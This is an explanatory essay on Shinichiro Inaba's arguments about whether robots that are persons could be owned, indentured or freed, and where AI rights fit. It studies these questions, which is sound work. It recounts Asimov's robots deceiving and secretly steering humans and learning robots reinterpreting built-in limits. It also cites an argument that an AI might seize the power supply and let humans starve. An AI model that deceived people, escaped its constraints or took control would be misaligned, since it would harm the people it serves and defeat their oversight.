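# Shinichiro Inaba on robots as property, slaves or workers

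## Who is Shinichiro Inaba, and which robots is he asking about?

Shinichiro Inaba is a Japanese social philosopher who studies what would happen to ownership, labour and capital if a machine were a person. "Person" here means a being that holds rights and can answer for what it does, whatever its body is made of. Modern law treats everything that is not a person as a thing that somebody can own. A robot with the abilities of an adult human would be hard to classify, because it would be manufactured and sold like any other machine but would behave like a human. Inaba holds that owning such a robot would bring back slavery, and he looks for another arrangement that a manufacturer could still afford.

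According to the author's note for Inaba (2019), *AI時代の労働の哲学* ("A Philosophy of Labour for the Age of AI"), Inaba was born in Tokyo in 1963, studied sociology at Hitotsubashi University and completed the doctoral coursework in economics at the University of Tokyo. He taught in the economics faculty at Okayama University before moving to Meiji Gakuin University. The entry *稲葉 振一郎* in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, lists him as a professor in Meiji Gakuin's sociology faculty in 2025. His background in economics shows in his work on robots, where he considers who will bear the cost of a robot soon after he considers what it deserves.

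### From a book on manga to an essay on ownership

Inaba's robot argument goes back to his 2005 book on the science fiction manga of Yūichi Hasegawa, which he later cites as his source when he explains how a robot might pass from a master's control to freedom. He presented the argument to a bioethics study group in Kyoto in September and December 2013, and wrote it up as *宇宙倫理・ロボット倫理・ヒューマン・エンハンスメント倫理の交差点* ("The Intersection of Space Ethics, Robot Ethics and Human Enhancement Ethics"). The paper appears to have been published in 2014. *宇宙倫理学研究会* ("Space Ethics Research Group"), a survey of the field by Kureha, Iseda and colleagues, including Inaba, dates his first papers joining these subjects to that year.

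Inaba's 2014 paper introduces robots through a discussion of space travel. A probe near another star cannot wait for orders from Earth, because messages take years to arrive, compared with minutes or hours inside the solar system. Inaba reasons that if the probe might also meet intelligent life, it would be best to put a robot with roughly human intellect on board. He then sets space travel aside and asks what it would mean to have such a robot at all.

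He presented the case again in a lecture at Kochi University of Technology in May 2015, Inaba (2015), *宇宙倫理学の試み* ("An Attempt at Space Ethics"), this time starting with the robots. His 2016 book *An Introduction to Space Ethics* has a chapter on autonomous robots and robots that are persons. He published two more books in 2019. The last chapters of the book on labour discuss the breakdown of the division between persons and things and the relation of AI to capital, and *Do We Need a Galactic Empire?* deals with robots and the future of humanity. He returned to the subject in a 2023 essay on ownership.

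Inaba, a philosopher of law and markets, explains why he spends so much time on novels and comics with an argument about forecasting. In much of modern science, researchers predict a system's path by writing differential equations for it, entering its present state and computing what follows. This method is hard to apply to living things and societies, because new factors keep appearing along the way. Some are truly new and others were previously too small to matter, but both increase the number of variables during the process. A modeller could add a hidden variable that controls how many variables there are, but would have to know already what is coming. Inaba compares this to fixing a match, because it works only for events that have already happened.

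Inaba thinks research can sketch the range of things that might happen and the factors that might matter, while fiction describes one of these possibilities vividly enough for people to grasp it intuitively. He thinks it is basically fruitless to read a novel as a forecast.

Inaba (2023), *Isaac Asimov and the Current State of Space Science Fiction*, his English-language article, has a good example of what he gains from the method. In Asimov's early stories, robots are finished products, and one that misbehaves is defective. From the 1970s, Asimov let his robots learn and change, and some went on to claim human rights. No engineer had built such a robot, but Asimov had changed one assumption about the product, and its legal position changed as a result. Inaba looks for this kind of dependence in fiction, then has to argue for it on other grounds. Readers who don't enjoy manga can skip the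 stories and lose little, because the argument rests on premises from law and economics.

### The loom and the two weavers

In economics, a capital good is a produced thing that somebody owns and uses to produce other things, such as a loom in a weaving shed. The owner owes it nothing and may run it all night, sell it or break it up for parts.

Free labour is work sold by a person whom nobody owns and who may leave the job. A hired weaver, for example, works for a wage and can quit. Slavery is the ownership of a person. An enslaved weaver may do the same work, but the master owns the weaver as he owns the loom, and the weaver cannot quit.

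Now suppose a mill buys a robot that weaves. A factory made the robot and the mill bought it to make cloth, so it looks like a capital good. If it can also weigh up a situation, refuse an order and take the blame for a mistake, it looks like a weaver, and someone has to say which of the two weavers it is. Whether the mill has this problem depends on the kind of robot it bought.

### Tools, animals and artificial persons

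Inaba distinguishes robots by their autonomy and by whether anyone can hold them responsible. The lowest category is tools, which are machines that extend a human body or run through a fixed program. They have no mind, and people may treat them as things. They require no ethics beyond the kind that already covers defective products.

Robots at the next level have about as much autonomy as a working animal or a pet. Inaba compares them to a sheepdog, which decides for itself how to turn the flock but cannot act as anyone's legal representative or bear legal or moral responsibility. In his view, owners must not abuse such a robot and should look after its welfare, but they need not respect its rights in the strict sense, because a being that nobody can hold responsible has none. This is the most contestable step in the scheme, since infants bear no responsibility either and most people think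 they have rights. Inaba could reply that an infant is on the way to becoming a responsible adult, but he does not discuss the case here.

Inaba considers these animal-level robots ethically harder than tools or person-like robots. The ethics of a tool is simple, and so in a way is the ethics of a person-like robot, since one can decide to treat it as a human being. For the robots in between, "rights" and "duties" cannot be the central concepts. Inaba expects people to work with "care" and "training" instead, as in virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character. He also expects most autonomous robots to be at this animal level.

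Inaba's question is most pressing for the robots he calls artificial persons (*jinkōjin*). The word is a counterpart to *shizenjin*, "natural person", his term for a biological human being who is a person. An artificial person is a manufactured being with human-level abilities and a claim to the same moral treatment as humans, which Inaba thinks people owe it in full. English-speaking lawyers often use "artificial person" for a company, but he explicitly excludes companies. A company acts only through the human beings who serve as its organs. An animal granted legal personality by a legislature would also need a human to sign on its behalf. The robot he has in mind would need no human to act for it.

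In the Kochi lecture, Inaba argues that a mind at the human level needs a society of other robots and people to deal with, and that a robot too unlike humans would grow up a "monster" outside it. In the 2014 paper, he draws on research into social intelligence and says outright that a robot that is a person must be humanoid. The paper's appendix makes that claim look too strong. There he discusses *PLUTO*, Naoki Urasawa's manga based on an *Astro Boy* story, in which huge combat robots keep a second, human-looking body for daily life. He also discusses Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, where some of the "people" are software with no physical body, and he ends by counting software beings among the artificial persons who might earn a living beside humans. His argument seems to require a being that can live among others and communicate with them, and a human shape is one way to achieve that.

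Inaba concludes that being designed with built-in limits does not separate robots from people either. A manufacturer can build in constraints, such as the Three Laws of Robotics in Asimov's fiction, which forbid a robot to harm a human and require it to obey orders. But Inaba points out that an autonomous robot goes on learning after it leaves the factory, so the constraints cannot be absolute. Humans have constraints too, and they have found ways around some of them. They cannot fly as birds do, so they use engines and balloons.

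### When does a machine count as a person?

Inaba deals only briefly with how anyone would recognise an artificial person, and he admits this. He proposes that if people cannot help treating the finished machine as a human being, then one may regard it as roughly as intelligent and free as a human. He does not claim that anyone can build such a machine. In the Kochi lecture, he separates whether such a robot is possible in principle from whether it is technically feasible or worth the trouble, and from whether anyone should make it. He says only that nobody has shown it to be impossible in principle.

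The test concerns conduct and how people respond to it. A robot of the relevant kind "has a mind" in the sense that, seen from outside, it behaves just as a being with a mind would, and Inaba adds that this holds whether or not a mind is really there. His later research note on personal identity and the survival of humanity, *世代間倫理の論じ方* ("How to Discuss Intergenerational Ethics"), suggests why he might leave the question of consciousness open. He grants there that the first-person stream of experience may be what people really care about, but says that it by definition lacks objectivity and so may lie beyond what moral philosophy can handle. If that is right, a test for personhood that required proof of inner experience could never give a result.

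Inaba sets aside the question of whether artificial persons feel anything. This is reasonable, because courts and employers already judge responsibility by what people say and do, and they could judge a robot the same way. It works less well for animal-level robots, which Inaba expects to be the most common. Their whole claim on their owners is that they should not suffer abuse, and it is hard to see what would count as abuse if they feel nothing.

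The test can also go wrong in both directions. People may warm to a machine just because it has a pleasant manner. Inaba's criterion of responsibility helps here, since people also feel fond of pets, and what matters is whether they find themselves holding the robot to its word. The opposite error is harder to guard against. Slaveholders lived beside human beings who had every ability on Inaba's list and still treated them as property. Whether "people cannot help it" therefore depends on who they are and what their society has taught them to notice.

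### A liberal society that stays liberal

Inaba explicitly assumes a society that still has a market economy and the rule of law, probably with a pluralist liberal democracy, and whose leading political ideal is still the equal guarantee of basic rights, with liberty at their centre. The assumption expresses his own values, so he is asking which futures people with those values could accept, even if they would not choose them. It is also a forecast, because he expects a civilisation with advanced robots still to have markets and courts. He notes that forced labour still exists and that one may doubt whether today's societies are liberal enough.

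The later research note shows that the restriction was deliberate. In the 2016 book, Inaba asked whether a stable, capitalist and liberal world would have any reason to settle space. He left out the threat of human extinction partly because it is too strong a reason. Once someone invokes it, he writes, almost anything might seem justified. The same caution applies to robots, since a government that feared for its people's survival could argue for manufacturing persons and putting them to work, and the ordinary case would never be considered.

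Hirotsugu Oba's review of the 2016 book, *稲葉振一郎著『宇宙倫理学入門』* (2018), questions the assumption. Oba observes that nationalism has driven space programmes more than liberalism has, and suggests that liberalism, as a product of the modern era, may not last. In an age of interstellar flight, Oba adds, AI that surpasses humans might take the leading role. Oba is writing about space, but the same doubt applies to robots. It seriously weakens Inaba's forecast, because nothing in his argument shows that equal rights will last. It affects the other half of the assumption less, because someone who believes in equal rights today can still ask what those rights would allow a robot's buyer to do, even if a later society stops caring about the answer.

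## Can a robot that is a person be bought and owned?

Somebody has to pay for a robot before it can work, and people usually pay for machines in order to own them. Inaba argues that this arrangement fails when the robot is an artificial person, no matter who ends up as the owner.

### Who owns it, and who pays?

Inaba sees less of a problem with the first few prototypes. Their developers would raise them carefully, send them out into society as adults and keep helping them, and he assumes that society would share the cost. The trouble begins once factories can mass-produce artificial persons. Factories need customers, and Inaba asks what those customers would be paying for.

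If the mill buys the robot, it owns a person, and nobody can allow that without also allowing slavery. If the maker keeps the robot instead, the maker is the slaveholder. The remaining possibility is that the maker gives up ownership and frees the robot on the day it is finished. Inaba sees no violation of rights in this, but the maker has spent its money and has nothing to sell, so it has no reason to build another.

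The two slavery cases require few assumptions. Treating a robot kindly does not answer the objection, because a mill that did so could still sell it the next week. Having made the robot is not enough to justify owning it either, since parents make their children and do not own them. Inaba accepts that humans are in a sense the robots' creators, as manufacturers and managers, but he denies that they are gods. He writes that robots and natural persons would be equals before a god.

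One could also question whether everything is either a person or a thing, as David Gunkel does in his book *Person, Thing, Robot*, which Hayate Shimizu (2025) reviews in *ロボットは人格か、モノか、それ以外か* ("Is a Robot a Person, a Thing or Something Else?"). This objection matters for a robot at the level of a sheepdog. It helps the mill less, because the mill's robot has everything that makes a human being a person. A separate category for such beings would probably amount to a lower class of person.

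The case of immediate freedom is less secure. Inaba himself says that whoever makes a person becomes responsible for it, and a maker that releases the robot without support has hardly met that responsibility. Somebody would have to pay for the robot's start in life as well as its construction. Inaba is also quick to assume that no one will pay without getting ownership in return. Governments pay for schools without owning the pupils, and they could fund robots for similar reasons. He would probably reply, as he remarks later in the paper, that a society in need of persons can simply have children. Public funding is possible, but it's hard to see why voters would choose it.

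### From capital good to worker

Inaba does not work through the maker's accounts, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a robot costs 10 million yen to build and does weaving worth 2 million yen a year after power and repairs. As a capital good, it earns back its cost in five years, ignoring interest. If it lasts for ten, the mill can pay the factory's price and still make a profit.

If the robot is a person, the mill can only hire it. If mills compete for weavers, the robot's wage rises towards 2 million yen a year. The mill does about as well as it would with any other weaver, and the factory loses 10 million yen. The robot's body and software are the same in both versions, but it has moved from capital to labour because the law now lets it keep what it earns.

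A milder form of this problem arises with what economists call "human capital", the skills and training that make a worker productive. An employer who pays for training cannot stop the worker from taking the skill to a competitor, so employers are wary of paying for training that is useful elsewhere. With an artificial person, the investment covers the worker's whole body and mind, and the maker loses all of it if the robot leaves. This comparison is the report's extension of Inaba's argument. It is imperfect because a human trainee can agree to lower pay during training, while nobody can make that bargain with a robot before building it.

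### Why not build in obedience?

The mill might care less about the legal title if it could be sure the robot would do as it was told. Inaba has some sympathy with this view, since a robot is expensive and its owner will want loyal work at least until it has paid for itself. Someone who cannot treat a robot even as a servant has little reason to buy one.

But Inaba thinks an autonomous robot without this danger would be useless for complicated work. A tool moves only when someone operates it, whereas people would buy an autonomous robot so that they could hand over a job more or less whole and stop supervising it. The robot must therefore use its own judgement, which means it can decide against its owner. Inaba adds that the master would face a practical difficulty if the robot ran away or rebelled, because there is a limit to how far anyone can take responsibility for such a being, as there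 is for parents with a child.

A manufacturer could try to solve this with rules like Asimov's Three Laws, which rank human safety above obedience and obedience above the robot's own survival. In his article on Asimov, Inaba describes how the novelist later undermined this scheme. Two robots, Daneel and Giskard, discuss what protecting human beings involves and arrive at the Zeroth Law, which overrides the other three and forbids a robot to harm humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm.

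In the 2014 paper, Inaba stresses that the robots arrived at this law themselves and were not given it by humans. They go on to deceive people and secretly steer them for humanity's benefit. Inaba notes in the later article that Giskard also recognizes that "humanity" is an abstract idea, so the robots have to judge each time what serves it. Their human makers wanted them to take orders, but they end up deciding what is good for humans. The story doesn't need a malfunction to explain this, because the robots only had to think hard about what their instructions meant.

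The novel illustrates a plausible way for this to happen, though it cannot prove that real robots would do it. A general rule needs interpretation, and a robot that keeps learning may come to interpret the rule differently than its makers do. This gives some support to Inaba's view that built-in limits are never absolute.

Inaba's comparison with humans, who also get round some of their limits, is weaker than it looks. He presents it as a point about limits on what a being is able to want, but his examples, such as flying like a bird, are things that people want and cannot do. People got round that limit because they wanted to fly. A robot with no wish to disobey would have no such motive to get round its limits.

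### Could a robot be useful and never refuse?

For many jobs, a robot can be worth having without the power to refuse. A weaver left in charge of an order chooses which loom to use and when to stop and oil it, but none of these choices involves deciding whether to weave at all. The sheepdog in Inaba's own example has useful autonomy of this kind.

The premise is more plausible for work that nobody can specify in advance. Suppose the mill's owner tells the robot to run the looms all night, and the robot smells smoke. The owner would want it to stop the looms. To do this, the robot must be able to set aside an order when following it would defeat the order's purpose, so the job does require some power to refuse.

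But the robot that stops the looms refuses for the mill's sake, unlike an enslaved weaver who runs away for his own. A robot may not need interests of its own that it would put before the owner's in order to manage a weaving shed well. Daneel and Giskard fall between that robot and the runaway, since they act for humanity rather than for themselves, but no individual human can count on them to obey.

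Inaba's premise therefore holds only in part. A robot trusted with open-ended work can come to disobey its owner even if it only ever wanted to serve. Whether it would also want to leave depends on what its designers made it want and how much later learning changes that. The slavery argument holds either way, because a contented slave is still somebody's property. The practical warning that masters would find such robots unmanageable is weaker.

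### A one-way mission to another star

An interstellar probe gives a buyer the best justification for ordering a robot that is a person. Inaba estimates that a ship travelling at a few per cent of the speed of light would need centuries to reach even stars about ten light years away. A human crew would have to raise several generations on board and carry fuel for slowing down and coming home. A small probe that never returns avoids most of this. It could wait years for instructions while in orbit, but it could not wait once it had landed and met somebody. Such a meeting might come as a surprise, because astronomers on Earth could detect a distant civilisation that used radio but would struggle to detect one that had not yet industrialised.

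Inaba thinks the need is limited, because ordinary probes are good enough for studying stars and planets and contact is unlikely. In the Kochi lecture, he adds that a visit would make sense only if observers on Earth had already found a strong candidate.

Even then, the mission explains only why someone would want the robot. Inaba calls this the demand side, and doubts that anyone may supply a person made for a set purpose and force them to carry it out. The planners also cannot weigh the scientific value against the robot's rights. Either they may not restrict those rights at all, or they may do so only with proper compensation, which becomes part of the mission's cost.

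Inaba compares the robot to a human whose body engineers alter for space. An adult must at least give informed consent to such changes. Altering someone genetically before birth is far harder to justify, and perhaps impossible. A robot designed for a space mission seems closer to the unborn child, because it can't be asked for consent until it has been built.

The lecture compares this robot with a human volunteer. Inaba observes that there are many humans, and some are eccentric enough to volunteer for a suicidal mission and take responsibility for the choice. A robot built for the mission never had a choice of how to live, so planners must take more care over the robot than over the human, which he calls paradoxical. He traces the paradox to guardianship. The robot is in other people's keeping, as children, slaves and pets are, and the people who ought to protect it also want it to go on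 the mission.

Inaba insists that the robot must volunteer, but he gives no test for this. Its agreement means little if the designers installed the wish to go. It would mean more from a robot that had lived outside the programme, had other work open to it and could decline without penalty. A one-way mission is also hard to reconcile with free labour, because nobody can resign halfway to another star. That is true of human volunteers too, so the choice before launch matters more than usual.

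Robots might still make better volunteers than humans. Inaba suggests that a robot could move its mind between bodies, or keep its mind on a network and operate a body from a distance, within limits. It might then give up less by going on the mission, and accept a smaller reward. But the budget must include a reward that would motivate it, so even a robot sent to another star would be budgeted for as a worker.

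Inaba thinks robots willing to take part in space exploration are most likely to be found where many kinds of artificial and altered people already live together. He rejects creating such a society for that purpose, because he thinks it would get the priorities backwards and conflict with liberal principles. If one developed for other reasons, a space agency could recruit there like any other employer.

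## Could the robot work off its cost and become a free worker?

Selling the robot brings back slavery, but freeing it on its first day leaves the maker unpaid. Inaba starts from the question of why people have children and arrives at a compromise in which a buyer may keep the robot until it has earned back its cost and must then free it.

### Raised like a child, bound like a servant

Inaba thinks people have children for roughly three reasons. Some parents hope the child will earn money and support them later, some want an heir for the property or the family business, and others just want somebody to love. People therefore already bring persons into the world with purposes in mind. Inaba doesn't condemn this, but he thinks modern ideas of basic rights rule out forcing children to serve those purposes. Parents may hope that a daughter will take over the shop, and may steer her towards it,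 but they cannot make her do it. Birth rates have fallen under these rules, but he sees little danger that people will stop having children altogether.

He would treat robots almost the same way. The buyer pays for the robot and may hold it for a limited time, on condition that it later goes free. Until then, the buyer may ask for enough work or company to justify the expense and the responsibility for what the robot does. Once the buyer has recovered the investment, the robot should go free if it wants to and has shown that it can. If both want to continue, they sign an employment contract on new terms. The mill's weaver might keep working at the same loom, but it would earn a wage and could quit.

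Inaba likens the robot's position to that of a freed slave or a *nenki bōkōnin*, a servant bound to a master for a fixed number of years, and in the appendix he adds "debt slave". He leaves unclear whether the buyer owns the robot. In the main text the buyer has "possession", as a tenant has of a flat that somebody else owns, but in the appendix the buyer is an "owner" who eventually gives up "ownership". An owner could sell the robot to another mill in its second year, so the objection to owning a person would apply for the whole term. The proposal is easier to defend if the buyer has a claim on some years of the robot's work but cannot sell the robot.

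It is also unclear who would decide whether the robot is able to live freely. The mill knows the robot best, but it also has the most to lose by admitting that the robot is ready. Human children, by contrast, legally become adults at a set age, whether or not their parents think they are ready.

Inaba writes that the arrangement will be stable only if the robots clearly demand their rights. This condition is awkward because manufacturers can influence how readily a robot complains, and their customers would prefer one that rarely does. Even with the system in place, Inaba expects frequent abuse, far crueller than what slaves, servants and children have suffered, and more tension than usual in normal cases. He doesn't argue for this forecast, but one possible reason to expect worse abuse is that a master can have a damaged robot repaired, and so has less to lose by mistreating it.

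### How long until it is free?

Take the invented robot that costs 10 million yen to build, but let it earn 2.5 million a year after upkeep, and let the unpaid part of its cost grow by 5% interest a year. After one year it owes 10.5 million less 2.5 million, which is 8 million. The balance then falls to 5.9 million, 3.7 million and 1.4 million, and the robot clears it during the fifth year, about 4.6 years after it started. For a cost C, yearly earnings E and an interest rate r, the number of years is:

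n = −ln(1 − rC/E) / ln(1 + r)

The formula has no solution if the yearly interest, rC, is as large as the robot's earnings after upkeep. The mill can cause this by raising the upkeep charges. It controls the building, the electricity and the spare parts, and a robot that cannot leave has to take them at the mill's price. If the charges rise by 2 million yen a year, the robot has only 0.5 million left, which just covers the 5% interest on its 10 million yen debt, so the debt never shrinks.

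So "until the investment is recovered" is a workable rule only if somebody other than the mill sets the charges, or if the law fixes a maximum term after which the robot leaves, whatever it still owes.

Even with honest bookkeeping, a robot would gain little freedom if factories could build as many robots as they liked. A buyer of a robot that lasts ten years gets the 10 million back with 5% interest as long as the robot earns about 1.3 million a year. If robots earned 2.5 million, factories would build more of them, and competition would push their earnings down towards 1.3 million. At that level, a robot would take ten years to clear its debt and would go free at about the time it wore out. A more durable body wouldn't help, because buyers could then accept even lower annual earnings.

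A maximum term would help here too. If the limit were five years, nobody would order a robot that earned less than about 2.3 million a year, so factories would stop building sooner. The maker would also have less incentive to build robots, but that is unavoidable if the robot is to have any free life to look forward to.

### A debt the robot never agreed to

The robot starts life owing money for its own manufacture, whereas a migrant who signed an indenture to pay for a sea passage could, at least in principle, have stayed at home. The argument that the robot would not exist otherwise, and that a few years of work is little to ask in return for a life, proves too much. It would also justify holding the robot until it broke down, as long as its life was still worth living.

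The comparison with children does not supply the missing consent. Children don't agree to be born either, but parents don't charge them for their upbringing and may not sell them to an employer. The two comparisons also give different release dates. A child becomes free on growing up, whatever the parents spent, while an indentured servant becomes free when the term ends or the debt is paid. If robots were treated like children, one that left the factory able to do an adult's work would be free at once, and its maker would again go unpaid. Inaba in effect justifies holding the robot by comparing it to a child, but sets its release date by comparing it to a servant. A new robot might well need a guardian while it learned to live among people, but the length of that period would not depend on the robot's price.

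International law is a further difficulty, because the United Nations' 1956 Supplementary Convention on the Abolition of Slavery commits its parties to abolishing debt bondage. Its first article defines this as a debtor pledging his own services, or those of somebody under his control, as security for a debt, when either the value of the work does not reasonably go towards paying the debt or the length and nature of the service have no defined limit. The arrangement at the mill with the inflated upkeep bill would meet both conditions. An honest mill with a fixed term might fall outside the definition. But the same article covers handing over a child for the exploitation of its labour, so taking the child analogy literally would make Inaba's legal position worse. Although the drafters had only human beings in mind, someone who believes that artificial persons deserve equal treatment can hardly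 use that as a defence.

It is also unclear how much each robot should owe. A robot's body has a price, but most of the cost of its mind may lie in developing the first one. Suppose a company spends 10 billion yen on development and expects to make 1,000 robots. Each one's share is 10 million yen. If the company later makes 100,000, the share falls to 100,000 yen, and a company that kept charging the old amount would collect a trillion yen for a 10-billion-yen investment. The thousandth robot could fairly object to paying more than the last. Some robots will also break before they have paid anything. If one in five did, the other four would have to cover its share, raising each one's debt from 10 million yen to 12.5 million and its time in service from about 4.6 years to 5.9.

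### Would this be slave law again?

Some legal writers have looked to Roman slavery for a status that would suit machines. Roman slaves were property, but they were also human beings with a will of their own. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) recounts that they gained the ability to buy property and run businesses for their masters as Roman society grew more complex, although their lack of formal legal duties strained the system. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) discusses the work of Andrew Katz and Ugo Pagallo, who find a model for AI in the *peculium*, a fund that a slave could manage without being a legal person.

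David Gunkel rejects a status that is both person and thing, even though he doubts that everything must be one or the other. Smith (2023), in *Person, Thing, Robot*, a review of Gunkel's book of the same name, reports that Gunkel calls such proposals "Slavery 2.0". Gunkel argues that anyone who adapts slavery for robots does so from within "a particular cultural norm", and that extending this norm to other cultures risks repeating the injustices of colonialism. He also argues that slave law would cause worse problems than the one its supporters want to solve.

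Inaba's best reply is that his scheme is meant to end the status Gunkel objects to. The Roman proposals would keep the machine as a useful slave, whereas Inaba treats the robot as a person from the start and tolerates its service only because somebody has to pay for its construction. He draws on a Japanese form of service as well as on the freed slave, which is a fairly good answer to the cultural objection that he is exporting Roman law. But his reply does little about the harm to the robots, because he himself predicts cruelty worse than anything in the history of slavery.

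The computer scientist Joanna Bryson draws a different conclusion from the same facts about manufacture. In *clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) argues that people should not make moral subjects, because in practice they will own whatever they make. Inaba's proposal requires owners to release their robots on the due date. He also predicts abuse, which suggests that many owners would resist. This is a reason to take Bryson's premise seriously, even if one hopes the law could enforce the release.

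### Paying to stay switched on

A freed robot would have to buy its own electricity and repairs. Inaba explores a version of this problem through Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*, in which dead people live on as "Copies", software made by scanning them. Most Copies pay for the computing time they need with returns on money they invested while alive. Flesh-and-blood people control most of the computers. When computing time gets expensive, ordinary Copies have to run more slowly, give up some of their senses or stop for a while. Even the richest run at no more than a tenth of human speed.

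Inaba says the Copies don't get jobs because they are too slow. In Egan's *Diaspora*, the software people think tens or hundreds of times faster than humans and control their own computers, so they don't need to trade with anyone. Inaba is more interested in a world between these extremes, where software people are fast enough to sell their work but still need humans and physical robots to build and maintain their hardware. They could process information or operate machines in dangerous places. They could also run virtual theme parks for human visitors and play the characters, an idea Inaba borrows from the novelist Hirotaka Tobi. He thinks a software society could last if it and humans depended on each other in this way.

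But a free worker who must keep paying for computing time is not in a strong position to refuse a bad job. Whoever supplies the computing time can switch the worker off, which gives them much the same power as the mill had when it charged for upkeep. A software person who fell behind on payments might well sign up for another term of service to keep running. Easy copying makes this more likely, because new copies can enter any trade where software people earn more than their running costs, until earnings fall to that level.

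Inaba ends the paper with the opposite worry, that once artificial persons can support themselves, they will probably surpass natural persons in number and ability. He grants that humans would still have a comparative advantage in something, even if they were worse at everything, but asks what that could possibly be.

### What could humans still sell?

Someone who is worse at everything can still trade, as the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein show with an example in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026). They imagine Alice, a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant. Alice can do her own tax return in half an hour, while Betty needs an hour and charges $300. Half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring Betty. Betty has the comparative advantage in tax returns because she gives up less to do them.

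Alice will never pay Betty more than the $500 she would lose by doing the job herself. To extend the example, suppose Alice learns to do the return in 36 seconds, which would take $10 of her billable time. Betty could then charge at most $10 for an hour's work, or $80 for an eight-hour day. Both women would still gain from each deal, and Betty may still prefer $80 to nothing, but she could not live on it if food and a room cost $100 a day.

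The limit therefore depends on how fast Alice improves at tax returns compared with her other work. If her legal work had become 50 times as valuable while her tax work became 50 times as fast, the limit would be back at $500. For Inaba's question, this means humans would do best to sell the work at which artificial persons have improved least, relative to those persons' most valuable work. Nobody can say in advance what that work will be, and under the theory the wage could still fall below the cost of food.

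Salib and Goldstein add that software people face a different limit from Alice. She has only so many hours, but an AI system can copy itself, so it is probably limited by computer chips or energy instead. If chips are scarce, humans remain useful because they don't need chips to live. An AI system might pay them to maintain its servers and save its computing power for more valuable work. If energy is scarce, humans compete with the AI system for it, and the system can do the same work with less. In that case, Salib and Goldstein write, its incentive would be to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

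### Letting AI systems own property and sign contracts

Salib and Goldstein nevertheless want AI systems to have the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. They want to keep humans safe from capable AI systems with goals of their own, whether or not these systems are persons, whereas Inaba asks what people owe to a robot that is a person.

They model the danger as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. If humans and AI systems leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000 points. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Enforceable contracts add the option of trading. Each trade earns each side only 3 points, but trading can go on indefinitely, and after 1,667 trades each side has more than the 5,000 it could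 have won by attacking.

The result depends on patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, which means counting later gains for less, and say that including it would generally just require more trades. But more trades may not be enough. If each trade counted for 1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 300 points. With billions of trades a year, the discount on each would be tiny and their argument would hold. The argument is good for sides that trade often and expect to be around for a long time, but weak for an AI system that expects its owner to replace it next month.

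The model does help explain why Inaba cannot count on kind owners. Salib and Goldstein consider giving AI systems only basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted. An owner could still make such a system work around the clock, and treating it better would always leave the owner worse off. The system would therefore have good reason to doubt that the protections would last. Inaba's robot is in a similar position during its term of service. Trade is different because both sides gain from it.

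These rights could also fix part of Inaba's scheme. A robot that could sign contracts and keep its wages could leave the mill for a better employer and go on paying its debt. The mill could no longer inflate the upkeep bill, because the robot could rent a room and buy parts elsewhere. The law might replace the debt with a fixed share of the robot's wages for a set number of years, as some countries do with student loans. The robot would still not have agreed to pay, but nobody would hold it, and its work would be very close to free labour. The maker would take on more risk and would probably build fewer robots.

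Salib and Goldstein would withhold other rights, including privacy and self-improvement. They also oppose a right to reproduce, since an AI system can copy itself as easily as a person copies a file, and its copies could soon outnumber humans. This is hard to reconcile with Inaba's principle of equal treatment, because having children is a basic right for humans. Inaba could accept a limit that applied to everyone who makes artificial persons, including humans, since he already holds makers responsible for the persons they make. Such a limit would also slow the fall in wages.

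Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* recommends property and contract rights on economic grounds, citing estimates that AI workers could speed up progress as much as a new Industrial Revolution. Faster growth would make it easier to support everyone, but it would not determine who gets the income. In the discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an online post about Salib and Goldstein's article of the same name, a reader asks whether capable AI systems with property rights would soon own everything. The reply points to comparative advantage and to "cost disease", the tendency of slow, labour-intensive work to take up a larger share of the economy as other goods get cheaper. That would protect human wages only while people wanted work done that AI systems could not do cheaply. Without such work, humans would be like Egan's Copies, too slow to earn a living and dependent on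 the returns from what they already owned.

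## What would people own instead, and where do today's AI systems fit?

Inaba doubts that anyone will manufacture artificial persons in bulk, an assumption behind the fear that they will outnumber humans. Late in his 2014 paper, he calls a robot that is a person an idealised and extreme case, and he expects the robots people really build and own to be more like animals.

### Why build a person when you can have a child?

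Inaba's first reason is that people already have ways to get more persons. Those who want a child have one, and he thinks those who can't, even with medical help, would adopt before considering buying a manufactured child.

This is convincing for families but less so for companies. A mill owner wants weaving done, not an heir or somebody to love, and a child needs many years to become a weaver and may then prefer other work. If a factory could produce skilled artificial persons by the thousand, adoption would be no substitute. The mill owner would hold back mainly because the law required their release, so Inaba's forecast depends partly on somebody enforcing the rules he argues for. Without enforcement, a company could gain a lot by building persons and calling them machines.

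His second reason comes from engineering. In the Kochi lecture, he reports that many robotics researchers, especially those who work on practical machines, see little point in building a human-like robot even if it were possible. Humans are the most efficient choice for work that a human body can do. A robot is worth its price when it does something a human body can't, which usually requires a different shape.

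Inaba also thinks a human-level mind can only grow up in the company of others, which makes the engineering problem worse. The robots most worth building have bodies unsuited to life among people, so giving them human-level minds would seriously wrong them. Robots with suitable bodies do work that people can already do. Inaba therefore thinks a society could reasonably decide to make no artificial persons at all. In the lecture he calls autonomous robots an impractical luxury, and he quotes a line from Clifford Simak's novel *The Goblin Reservation* about people who made themselves pets.

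### The robots with two bodies

Urasawa's manga *PLUTO* gets around this problem by giving combat robots such as Brando and Hercules second, human-looking bodies. Even a robot that works in a park has one.

Inaba suspects that Urasawa gave the combat robots two bodies because they need a society. There are too few of them to form their own, and they have to work with other kinds of robot and with humans. Humans built all these robots and set the norms of the world they live in, so a robot needs to follow human speech and body language. A human-sized body makes that easier and fits human rooms and tools.

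Inaba then asks why anyone in the story needs autonomous robots, when a pilot could sit inside the machine or steer it from a distance. One reason is speed, since jet fighters are already close to the limit of what a pilot can handle. Another is distance, because nobody on Earth can steer a robot beyond the Moon's orbit in real time. Engineers could instead turn a human into a cyborg for such work, but the cyborg would still have the limits of a human nervous system and would need a second body to avoid becoming an outcast. Given these drawbacks, Inaba sees no reason to prefer a cyborg to a robot.

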